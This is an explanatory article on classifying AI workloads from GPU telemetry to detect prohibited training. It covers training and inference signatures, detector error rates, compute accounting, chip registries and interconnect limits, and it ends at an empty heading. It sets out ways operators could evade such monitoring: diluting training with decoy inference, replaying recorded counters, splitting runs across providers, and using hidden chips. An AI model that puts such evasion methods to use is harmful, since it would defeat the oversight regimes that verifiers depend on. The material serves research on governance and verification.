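# Classifying AI workloads from hardware telemetry to detect prohibited training

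## Training, inference and what chips reveal while they work

Classifying AI workloads from hardware telemetry means working out what kind of job a chip is running from measurements of its physical activity, such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. The chips are accelerators, the GPUs and TPUs that do the arithmetic of AI models. Most of the interest comes from proposals to limit the training of new AI models while leaving people free to use existing ones. Such a limit requires somebody outside the company running the chips who can tell the two activities apart.

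Suppose an inspector receives a day of readings from one rack of GPUs. The owner says the rack only runs a finished model to answer customers' questions. The readings show that the GPUs were busy nearly all day, with almost full memory and a power draw that rose and fell. The inspector has to decide whether the owner's account is true without seeing the model, the questions or the software. Busy GPUs with almost full memory fit that account, but they would also fit a rack that spent the night training a new model.

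The owner in this example is the operator (some papers say "prover"), the party that runs the chips and must follow the rule. The inspector is the verifier, who checks that the operator follows it. The declared work is what the operator says the chips are running, here only customer service.

### What happens in a training step, and what happens in an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with input text. Training changes the weights, while inference runs the finished model to produce outputs without changing the weights.

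Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error in the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it goes back through the same layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would alter the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The optimizer update then changes the weights. In the simplest version, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is its gradient and *η* is a small step size.

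The optimizer update probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 GPU and concluded that this drop, more than anything else, makes training recognizable. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update.

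Large models train on many accelerators at once, which must exchange gradients over the interconnect (the high-speed links between them) before starting the next step. The whole group therefore alternates between computing hard and pausing to communicate. In the simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle repeats about once a second.

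Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in a cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it with each token. A spring 2026 lecture at Princeton University gave timings for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, running on Microsoft's cloud: one second for prefill and 20 milliseconds for each token after that. At those speeds, a 500-token answer would take 11 seconds, ten of them in decode. The phases also strain different parts of the chip, with arithmetic speed limiting prefill and memory speed limiting decode, according to Lockwood's *LLM inferencing*.

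A serving system batches requests from many customers, and requests join and leave the batch at every decode step. In their model, Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore treat serving as lacking the steady rhythm of training.

Prefill may be a poor test case for inference, because it is essentially a training step's forward pass with nothing after it. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings all cover prefill without decode. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded decode, prefill and idle time separately, so "inference" can mean rather different physical activity from one experiment to the next.

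### Kinds of training

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict a large body of data. Many accelerators work in sync on this one job, often for weeks.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each step has the same three phases, but there are far fewer steps, and a small job may fit on a single GPU.

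LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical LoRA might train two thin matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together have under 1% as many weights. Because it trains so few weights, the optimizer update is short and leaves only a short trace in the power draw.

RL training (reinforcement-learning post-training) has the model produce many attempts at a task, called rollouts, then scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task involves actions such as running code, the model performs them in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Generating a rollout is ordinary inference, so an accelerator used for RL training may spend much of its time on inference, the same work that the owner of the inspected rack declared.

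Developers increasingly look to this later refinement, called post-training, for improvements, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report. A verifier who could recognize only pretraining would miss an increasingly important part of training.

### Where the readings come from

The cheapest readings come from counters that NVIDIA GPUs already keep and that software can fetch through the NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them, once a second:

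- GPU utilization
- memory utilization
- memory used
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processors
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host computer
- data received over PCIe

Fetching these readings does not measurably slow the GPU down, but they are cruder than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one program was running on the chip. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A trivial program that never stops would score 100%, so the inspector's "busy nearly all day" is very weak evidence by itself.

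DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, adds counters that measure the chip's computation more directly. They record how often the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) were active, how often memory was moving data, and how many bytes crossed NVLink, NVIDIA's interconnect between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation gives a default of one reading per second and a minimum interval of 100 milliseconds, with low overhead. Each value is an average over its interval, so in a one-second reading, a gigabyte sent in a single burst and a gigabyte sent steadily both register as one gigabyte per second.

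NVML itself now offers similar counters on GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards, also at intervals of 100 milliseconds or more. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected these counters once a minute for four weeks on 52 production machines with four H100 GPUs each. That rate is reasonable for managing a computing centre but far too slow for following training steps. Readings from NVIDIA's standard exporter are only twice as frequent by default, at one every 30 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. An operator's existing logs may therefore be too coarse for a verifier, even where the hardware could supply finer ones.

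Nsight Compute, a tool programmers use to debug GPU code, gives much more detail by measuring the individual programs that run on the chip. sept-usc's *Wave*, research software for checking claims about a model's size, relies on it. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300%, which turns a one-minute job into one of 13 to 54 minutes. That is too slow for monitoring a working data centre, but it might be acceptable for a spot check.

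Network readings matter because training the most advanced models requires fast communication between accelerators (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The NVLink and PCIe counters cover part of that traffic. A verifier could also tap the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes, short fingerprints of the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the data behind a given fingerprint. These taps would miss the traffic between GPUs inside the cluster.

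A weakness of all the on-chip counters is that their readings reach the verifier through hardware and software that the operator controls. The alternative is to measure a side channel from outside. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw or electromagnetic emission, that reveals something about the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that feed a single GPU and took about ten million samples a second, in five-second recordings. This was more than they needed, since nearly all of the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second. Kimpson later used about 200,000 samples a second and recorded for 23.4 hours in total. Both probes respond only to changes in current, so they show fluctuations in a GPU's power consumption but not its steady level.

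A probe on every GPU is a lot to ask of an operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham think it more realistic to meter the electricity supply of a rack or a whole building, with around ten readings a second. Two a second were enough in their simulations. The meter measures the combined draw of everything behind it, and the power supplies between it and the GPUs may smooth the signal. During a one-second training step, NVML gives one reading, such a meter about ten, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe ten million. In a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham list other possible outside sensors, namely an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera beside the rack, but they tested only power.

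### From readings to a verdict

A signature is a telemetry pattern characteristic of one kind of workload, such as the regular cycle of a large training run. Researchers have built two kinds of detector around signatures. A labelled classifier learns from examples of both permitted and prohibited work. A declaration check learns only from the declared work and flags anything unlike it, so nobody has to guess what cheating would look like.

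Either way, the detector takes a window of readings *x*, computes a score *s*(*x*), and flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. The detection rate is the share of training windows that it flags:

detection rate = (number of training windows with *s*(*x*) > *τ*) / (number of training windows)

The detection rate is the fraction of training windows that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of permitted-work windows that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The detection rate also depends on which windows count as training. Kimpson counts only windows with at least one complete training step and excludes those with just part of one.

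Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 98.2% accuracy on their whole collection of workloads, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, checking a GPU every half-minute would produce about 86 false flags a day (3% of 2,880 windows) even if the GPU did only permitted work, and an inspector would have a whole rack to monitor. Verifiers would therefore have to wait for flags to persist or accumulate. Kimpson's monitor, for example, starts an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows.

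### Disguise and forging

These rates all depend on the readings being true. An operator who wants to train in secret can mislead the verifier with either true or false readings, and the two methods require largely different defences.

Disguise means changing how prohibited work runs so that accurate readings resemble those of permitted work. In one disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, the operator dilutes LoRA training with decoy inference until the optimizer update takes up only about 1% of a recording. This slows training. On the four models for which they give figures, training throughput was 34 to 69% below that of ordinary full fine-tuning. A better detector can make disguises like this one harder or more expensive.

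Forging means falsifying or replaying the readings. An operator might record the counters for a day while the GPUs only serve customers, then send the verifier that recording while the GPUs train. A better detector would not help, because the data it receives really did come from permitted work. The threat is practical on current hardware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The proposed remedy is attested telemetry, in which protected hardware signs the readings so that the operator cannot alter them unnoticed.

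Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who rents GPUs and controls only the software running on them, from an operator who controls the machines. The tenant can disguise a training run but can't access the system that collects the readings. The operator who controls the machines can also access that system, and so could replay old counter readings. If the verifier measured electrical current with its own probe, and nobody tampered with the probe, this replay would fail, but the operator could still disguise the run in all the same ways.

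## The case for monitoring, premise by premise

The rule determines what the inspector should look for. Under a complete pause, any training would be a violation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies spend all of their computing power on inference. A detector that tells training from inference suits that rule well.

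Other rules apply only above a threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. To enforce a rule like that, a verifier has to recognize a training run, work out which chips belong to it, and measure its size.

A rule can also single out one kind of training. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed specifying which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and steering resources away from them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the example of a rule that would bar developers from training a model beyond a set score on a chosen test if the model has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

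A detector that works well for a total ban on training may be useless for a ban on one kind of training. Suppose a company runs 100 training jobs in a month. Five train autonomous agents, which the rule prohibits, and the other 95 improve translation or customer support, which it allows. A detector flags 98 of the 100 jobs as training, including all five prohibited ones, and never flags inference. All 98 flags would be correct under a total ban, but 93 of them are for jobs this rule allows. An inspector who picks a flagged job at random has about a one in twenty chance of finding a prohibited one, about the same as picking from all the company's training jobs without a detector.

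Classifying workloads more accurately wouldn't reveal what a model is being trained for. As Shavit points out, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists two easier targets, the amount of compute and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

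### From memory snapshots to public accounts

Most plans for checking such rules rely on telemetry less than one might expect. Shavit's early, detailed design hardly uses it. Each chip's built-in software would copy the model weights in its memory at random moments and log a hash of them. The operator would record the data and settings behind every training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and collect the hashes. They would then check that the recorded data and settings produce those weights, partly by repeating parts of the training.

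However, Shavit encountered the classification problem. People also use the same chips for climate modelling and other scientific work, and he saw no straightforward way to determine whether a given chip was training a neural network and should therefore be logging. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found a way to do this.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave classification a much larger role, with the cloud provider that rents out the chips as the verifier. Providers already keep billing records and measure power and network use for business purposes, and the six interviewed for the paper often used such data to understand customers' workloads. A provider could ask a large customer to declare what it was doing, check the declaration with an automatic classifier, and follow up when the result was unclear. The order itself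 is also evidence, since few customers rent tens of thousands of closely linked accelerators for anything except large-scale training.

They thought this was probably feasible for large pretraining and inference jobs. They also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and that customers with enough at stake would start to disguise their work.

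Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more doubtful, mainly because they asked how the United States and China might check on each other, so the party hiding a training run would be a state with first-rate engineers and hackers. They expected classification from power use and similar measurements to be difficult against such an opponent. It would become more feasible if the inspectors could see the code for a while, because they could then collect correctly labelled examples from the same chips they had to monitor. The kind of classification they found most promising relies on physically limiting the data that can leave a group of chips, so that large-scale training becomes inefficient.

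Another approach is to build the reporting into the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could report how much compute a job used, which other chips they were connected to and where they were. In a stricter version, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence. The verifier would then infer less from physical traces but depend more on the chip's security.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tried to fit the pieces together. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement:

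- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues leave workload classification off this list. They put it among the supplementary measures, with financial audits and checks on whether a company's story makes sense, because it is "too coarse-grained" to complete any part of the job. For example, it can't verify compliance with a rule against specific types of development. Heim co-wrote both this paper and the more hopeful one on cloud providers. The two papers are consistent if classification is good enough to help a regulator decide which customers to question but too weak to support a treaty between rivals.

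One of two further ideas that appeared in 2026 is for publicly funded computing centres to publish telemetry from their own work, labelled with what the chips were doing. Researchers could then build and attack detectors using data from real training runs. This would help the science, but the operators who volunteer are probably not the ones a verifier worries about.

The other is a public account of each company's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job with its GPU-hours, user and purpose, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Governments or companies could then cap the research share. In a blog version, Larsen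 and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

None of this is ready to use. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 1, 2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who describes himself as a non-expert, wrote that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites can check that a data centre is switched off. On this view, better tools would be valuable because they would let data centres switch back on for permitted work.

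### The argument in six premises

The case for using telemetry to detect prohibited training can be written as six premises. If all of them hold, a verifier can tell from the readings whether the operator is following the rule.

1. The verifier knows about all the chips that could carry out a violation.
2. The readings from those chips are true.
3. Prohibited and permitted workloads have different signatures.
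4. A disguise that hides the difference is either detectable or too costly to be worthwhile.
5. The class of work that the detector recognizes is the class that the rule prohibits.
6. The monitoring costs the operator and its customers no more privacy than they will accept.

The proposals rely on these premises to different degrees. A cloud provider checking its customers can be fairly confident of the second premise, because Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. That confidence is lost when the AI developer owns the data centre, as many do, or is a close partner of the company that owns it. Scher and Thiergart's doubts are mostly about disguised workloads.

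Baker and colleagues' objection that classification is too coarse bears on the fifth premise, and Dean and Larsen's categories illustrate the problem. Dean and Larsen count RL rollouts as internal inference, and they count internal inference as capabilities research if it helps to train better models. A cap on capabilities research would therefore apply to rollouts but not to answering customers, even if the two look alike in the telemetry.

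Privacy limits what a verifier can do to make the other premises hold. A verifier could settle many doubts about a workload by reading its code and data, but Heim and colleagues call routine access of that kind unacceptable. Telemetry is attractive partly because it reveals less than the code and data would.

An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest premise. Baker and colleagues note that a scheme's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance at its weakest point. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of recognizing training on the chips it monitors, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. An operator who can build a hidden data centre will train there, so the overall chance of catching the violation is roughly 20%.

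### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

The first premise therefore comes before any question about signatures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this premise matters even for rules that never mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Under almost any rule that leaves the chips running, a company could do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

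A large training run doesn't take many chips. If an accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, the figure Shavit uses for NVIDIA's H100, and achieves 40% of this during training, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would then need 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 800 chips running for a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped half a million H100s in 2023, so 800 is less than 0.2% of that year's shipments. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 8,000 chips.

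A verifier therefore cannot rule out training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips, as Shavit acknowledges. When he wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features his design needs, and governments might not have been able to locate some of them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but more efficient training methods counteract this by letting the same old chips produce a better model.

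The main reply is to follow chips from the factory. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a government could require a report of every sale and transfer and keep a registry. Inspectors would then ask to see chips at random, and check that each serial number matches and that the registered owner still has the chip. If a share *q* of the registered chips has gone missing, the number of random checks *n* that gives a probability *p* of asking for at least one of them is

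*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

If 800 of the 100,000 chips in a registry are missing, *q* is 0.8%, and a modest 287 checks give a 90% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If the same 800 are missing from a registry of ten million, the same chance requires almost 29,000 checks.

Shavit's full scheme uses the same kind of sampling to look for logged weights. Assuming a world total of ten million chips, he estimated that catching any run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 inspections each, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the total today is probably well above ten million, and more inspectors would be needed.

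Sampling works only for registered chips. Finding unregistered ones requires other evidence, such as location reports from the chips themselves, satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors would find a well-hidden site, such as one underwater, without a lead. They think whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project, because it needs many people who know about the work. Meta, for example, credited 529 contributors for its Llama 3 models. But they add that this number could fall as AI takes over more of the work, and that a state could limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group.

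### Runs split among providers and sites

An operator may not need hidden chips if it can divide one large run into pieces that each look harmless. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which a criminal breaks up a large payment to stay under a bank's reporting limit. A customer could train a model partly with one cloud provider and then continue with another, or use several at once, so that each provider would see only a run below the threshold.

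A single provider can fairly easily link the parts of a training run split across its own data centres. For runs split among several companies, Heim and colleagues propose that providers share records in a way that protects customers' privacy and complies with competition law. Providers should also record how fast a customer computes, as well as the running total, because a customer who leaves before reaching the threshold will still have used compute at the rate of a very large run.

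They also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies can supply that much compute. This argument applies to a developer who wants the full tenfold increase, but one who would settle for twice the threshold needs only three providers.

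The pieces may also be spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about training methods that let distant groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work on one model. A developer might accept the inconvenience to cheat on an agreement, but would otherwise have little reason to. A verifier could then no longer ignore small data centres, which is one of their reasons for tracking chips rather than buildings.

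MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that a US–Chinese agreement allow challenge inspections, in which either country could demand to see a site it suspects. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to advanced AI development.) The sites in a distributed operation have to exchange data to train a single model, so finding one may expose the others, even if the operator hides the traffic. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems too confident as a general claim, because detection depends on inspectors choosing at least one of the right sites and on how much the sites need to communicate.

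Several owners could also pool their chips, perhaps on a government's orders. An inspector who audited only one owner would find a small fraction of the training run. Shavit proposes monitoring all the owners as though they were one, which requires many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

### Counting the chip-hours

Once the verifier has a trustworthy list of chips, it can calculate a limit on what the operator could be hiding. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours in the period gives the total chip-hours available. The operator explains how it used them, the verifier checks the explanation, and the operator passes if too few hours remain unexplained for a violation. Heim and colleagues call the measuring part of this "compute accounting". A major advantage of this approach is that the verifier doesn't need to know what happened in the unexplained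 hours.

Here is an invented example. An operator has 10,000 accelerators of the kind described above, and the rule prohibits training runs of more than 10^25 operations. Over 90 days, the chips have 21.6 million hours between them. The operator submits this account:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | 17.9 |
| Small, permitted fine-tuning jobs | 1.5 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.6 |
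| Unexplained | 0.6 |
| Total | 21.6 |

A prohibited run needs 6.9 million chip-hours. The unexplained 0.6 million is only about 9% of that, so if the rest of the account is true, no violation took place during those 90 days.

The rest of the account is unlikely to be exactly right. Dean and Larsen think their basic method of public accounts can't verify a slowdown because it is too easy to cheat. But they think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to evade it. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, the operator in the example could hide 1.3 million chip-hours every 90 days. At that rate, the operator would need about 16 months to complete a prohibited run, if nobody connected the hidden hours from one period to the next.

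For an operator with 100,000 accelerators, the same 6% comes to 13 million chip-hours in 90 days, and that share could finish the run in seven weeks. A 6% error is less of a problem for Dean and Larsen, who want to limit the share of compute that goes to research, because a company that reports 15% but spends 21% has still slowed down. Under a ban on any run above a fixed size, the margin of error has to shrink as the operator's stock of chips grows, because an error that is harmless at one site can be more than enough to hide a violation at a larger one.

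The largest line in the account, the 17.9 million chip-hours for "answering customers", is also the most dangerous, because an operator could hide a prohibited training run less than half that size there. Baker and colleagues suggest three signs of such padding: the declared work appears needlessly slow, the chips draw more power than it requires, or their detailed physical signature looks wrong. Here, the verifier might calculate that an efficient operator could have served those customers in 11 million chip-hours, which leaves 6.9 million, just enough for the prohibited run. But the operator may only have inefficient software, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem.

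Telemetry classification could help by checking that the hours entered as inference look like inference. It would not have to be perfect, because disguising training also uses chip-hours. If the 34 to 69% slowdown from Gargiulo and Kulp's decoys applied to this much larger run, it would need between 10.5 and 22 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million. The upper figure is more than the whole site has in 90 days.

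However, a high average detection rate doesn't guarantee this result. Even if a classifier catches 98% of training in a test, the operator could find a disguise it misses and use that every time, so the hidden hours could far exceed 2%. This may be why Scher and Thiergart call the step from classified workloads to "too few hours left" non-trivial for most methods. The verifier needs to know how well the classifier does against the best available disguise, and how much that disguise slows training.

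## How pretraining differs from serving a model

Unless training and inference leave different traces, no one can check whether hours reported as inference were spent on it. Pretraining needs about eight times as much memory per parameter (model weight) as serving a model, and three times as much arithmetic per token. The largest difference is in communication, where the ratio can exceed 100,000.

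### Memory

A server usually stores each parameter as a two-byte (16-bit) number, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB of memory. Training the same model takes much more. Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.

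| What training stores | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of the squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

This model takes two 80 GB accelerators to serve and at least 14 to train, not counting memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. The 16-byte figure is a convention, and some developers use fewer bytes. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for restricting traffic in data centres, assumes about eight bytes for newer methods that use 8-bit numbers.

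The optimizer's averages take up the same amount of memory throughout training, whereas the cache in serving grows with every token and shrinks when conversations end. Llama 3 70B, Meta's model of this size, adds about 0.33 MB to the cache per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes 2.6 GB, and a hundred at once take 262 GB, more than the weights.

The memory counter often shows a flat line for both training and serving. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, reserves most of the accelerator's memory when it starts and manages the cache inside that block. The counter counts the whole block as used, even when the cache is nearly empty.

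Memory is more useful as a limit on what a group of chips can do. The two accelerators that serve the 70-billion-parameter model can't hold everything needed to train it, so an operator has to link more of them together or store part of the data elsewhere. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of this size with LoRA and kept the optimizer's data in the host computers' ordinary memory. This saves space on the accelerator, but the data must then keep crossing the PCIe link, which slows training and shows up in the PCIe counters.

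### Computation and energy

For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass takes about four. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, explain the difference: a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication on the way forward but two on the way back, one for the gradients of its inputs and one for the gradients of its weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes two. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 420 billion operations per token against 140 billion. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

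Rahman and Tajdari conclude that energy use reveals training whether or not the operator wants it to. They argue that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can shift this consumption around or train less, but can't update the weights without using energy for the backward pass.

Per token, this is roughly right when the inference consists of processing prompts. But a power meter measures energy per second:

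power = tokens per second × energy per token

An accelerator might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw 700 watts when fully busy. Processing prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model, it would handle about 2,860 tokens a second and use about a quarter of a joule on each. Training the model, it would handle only about 950 tokens a second and use about three quarters of a joule on each, because of the backward pass. A power meter would read 700 watts in both cases, since it measures the power drawn and not the number of tokens processed.

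Measurements on real machines support this. Wang and colleagues recorded GPU power about ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. In both, heavier work raised the power only until the GPU neared its limit, after which the work took longer. Vercellino and colleagues served Llama 3 70B on a machine with four H100s and a rated power of 3.52 kilowatts, and its consumption levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second. In their simulations of whole data centres, the serving site peaked at 80% of its rated power and the training and fine-tuning site at 73%. Their training jobs did not push the chips very hard, so a large pretraining run would probably draw a larger share of rated power.

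Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which training used more power than inference. This may be partly because customer demand for inference rises and falls, while a training run continues day and night. A provider with a long queue of requests could keep its serving GPUs as busy as GPUs used for training.

A verifier who knew the number of tokens could better judge whether serving explains the energy used. Running at 700 watts all day, the accelerator in the example could process 247 million prompt tokens. If it drew that much power but customers sent only 80 million, about two thirds of the energy would be unexplained.

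There may be an innocent explanation, because the energy used per inference token varies widely. Suppose two H100s generate a single answer with the 70-billion-parameter model. They must read all 140 GB of weights from memory for every token, which takes about 21 milliseconds. Even at half their maximum power, they use about 15 joules per token, 20 times as much as a training token in the example. Serving many customers at once reduces the energy per token, because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every customer. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of simultaneous requests from one to 256 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. To detect a threefold difference within a range that wide, a verifier would also have to know the batch sizes and the mix of prompts and answers.

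### Communication

Large training runs use many copies of the model. Each copy processes different text and so computes different gradients. Before each optimizer update, the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same change and stay identical. This gradient synchronization requires each copy to send and receive about one number per parameter at every step. Copies that serve customers have no gradients to average, and one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's, so each copy sends and receives little more than prompts and answers.

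*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic needed to train and serve DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB as 16-bit numbers. If each copy of the model sends and receives that amount in a ten-second training step, the traffic is about 270 GB a second. For inference, the paper assumes a group of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, which is 1.4 MB a second. Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much traffic.

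Scher and Thiergart had made a similar estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 GPUs per copy of the model and a training step of 6.2 seconds. They got 131 GB a second in each direction for training and 85 kB a second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. Both estimates are rough, but a tenfold error in either would still leave a very large gap between training and inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the traffic on real machines. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet, and sampled the traffic every 15 seconds. For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to only a few specialized parts). Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB a second. When they served Llama 2 70B to simulated customers, it was about 10 kB a second.

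One proposal would limit the link to 1 MB a second and add an extra alert if more than 2 GB crosses it within an hour. The alert would catch an operator who timed transfers to fall between the 15-second samples.

Images and videos are much larger than text. Generating one large image every two seconds produced traffic peaks of about 700 kB a second, just under the limit. An hour at that rate would total 2.5 GB and set off the alert, so a busy image service would probably need a higher limit. Five-second videos caused less traffic because the GPUs took so long to compute each one.

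The experiment probably exaggerates the gap between training and serving. The served language model fit on one server, so none of its internal traffic crossed the link between servers, while commercial services may spread a model over dozens of GPUs. The training software divided the weights between the two servers and fetched the missing parts again at every step, which creates more traffic than gradient synchronization alone. An operator trying to hide training would choose a method that sends less traffic.

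### Interconnect limits

A verifier could monitor this traffic. An interconnect limit, the method that Scher and Thiergart found most promising, goes further by restricting it. The chips are divided into groups called pods, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry prompts and answers but very little gradient data. At 1 MB a second, sending one set of DeepSeek R1's gradients would take more than two weeks.

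The verifier only has to make sure that the slow link is the only way out of the pod, so nobody has to interpret the traffic or see what it contains. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding against other connections with inspections, security cameras, and perhaps a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radios.

The proposed bandwidth limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and Thiergart suggest 125 kB (one megabit) a second for a pod of 128 GPUs, which is above the 85 kB they think inference needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 1 MB a second. Lucid Computing proposes 125 MB a second for a rack of 72 newer GPUs, because such a rack processes prompts much faster and a service that handles many images might need 30 to 60 MB a second.

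Lucid Computing adds two restrictions to make up for the looser limit. Each pod has only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model, and a router sends every request to a random pod, so that pods can't easily pass data to chosen partners. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times the usual GPU-hours. This figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of a design that the company had not yet built or tested against attackers. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, training could take as little as about 25 times the usual GPU-hours, according to the same analysis.

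### Training with less communication

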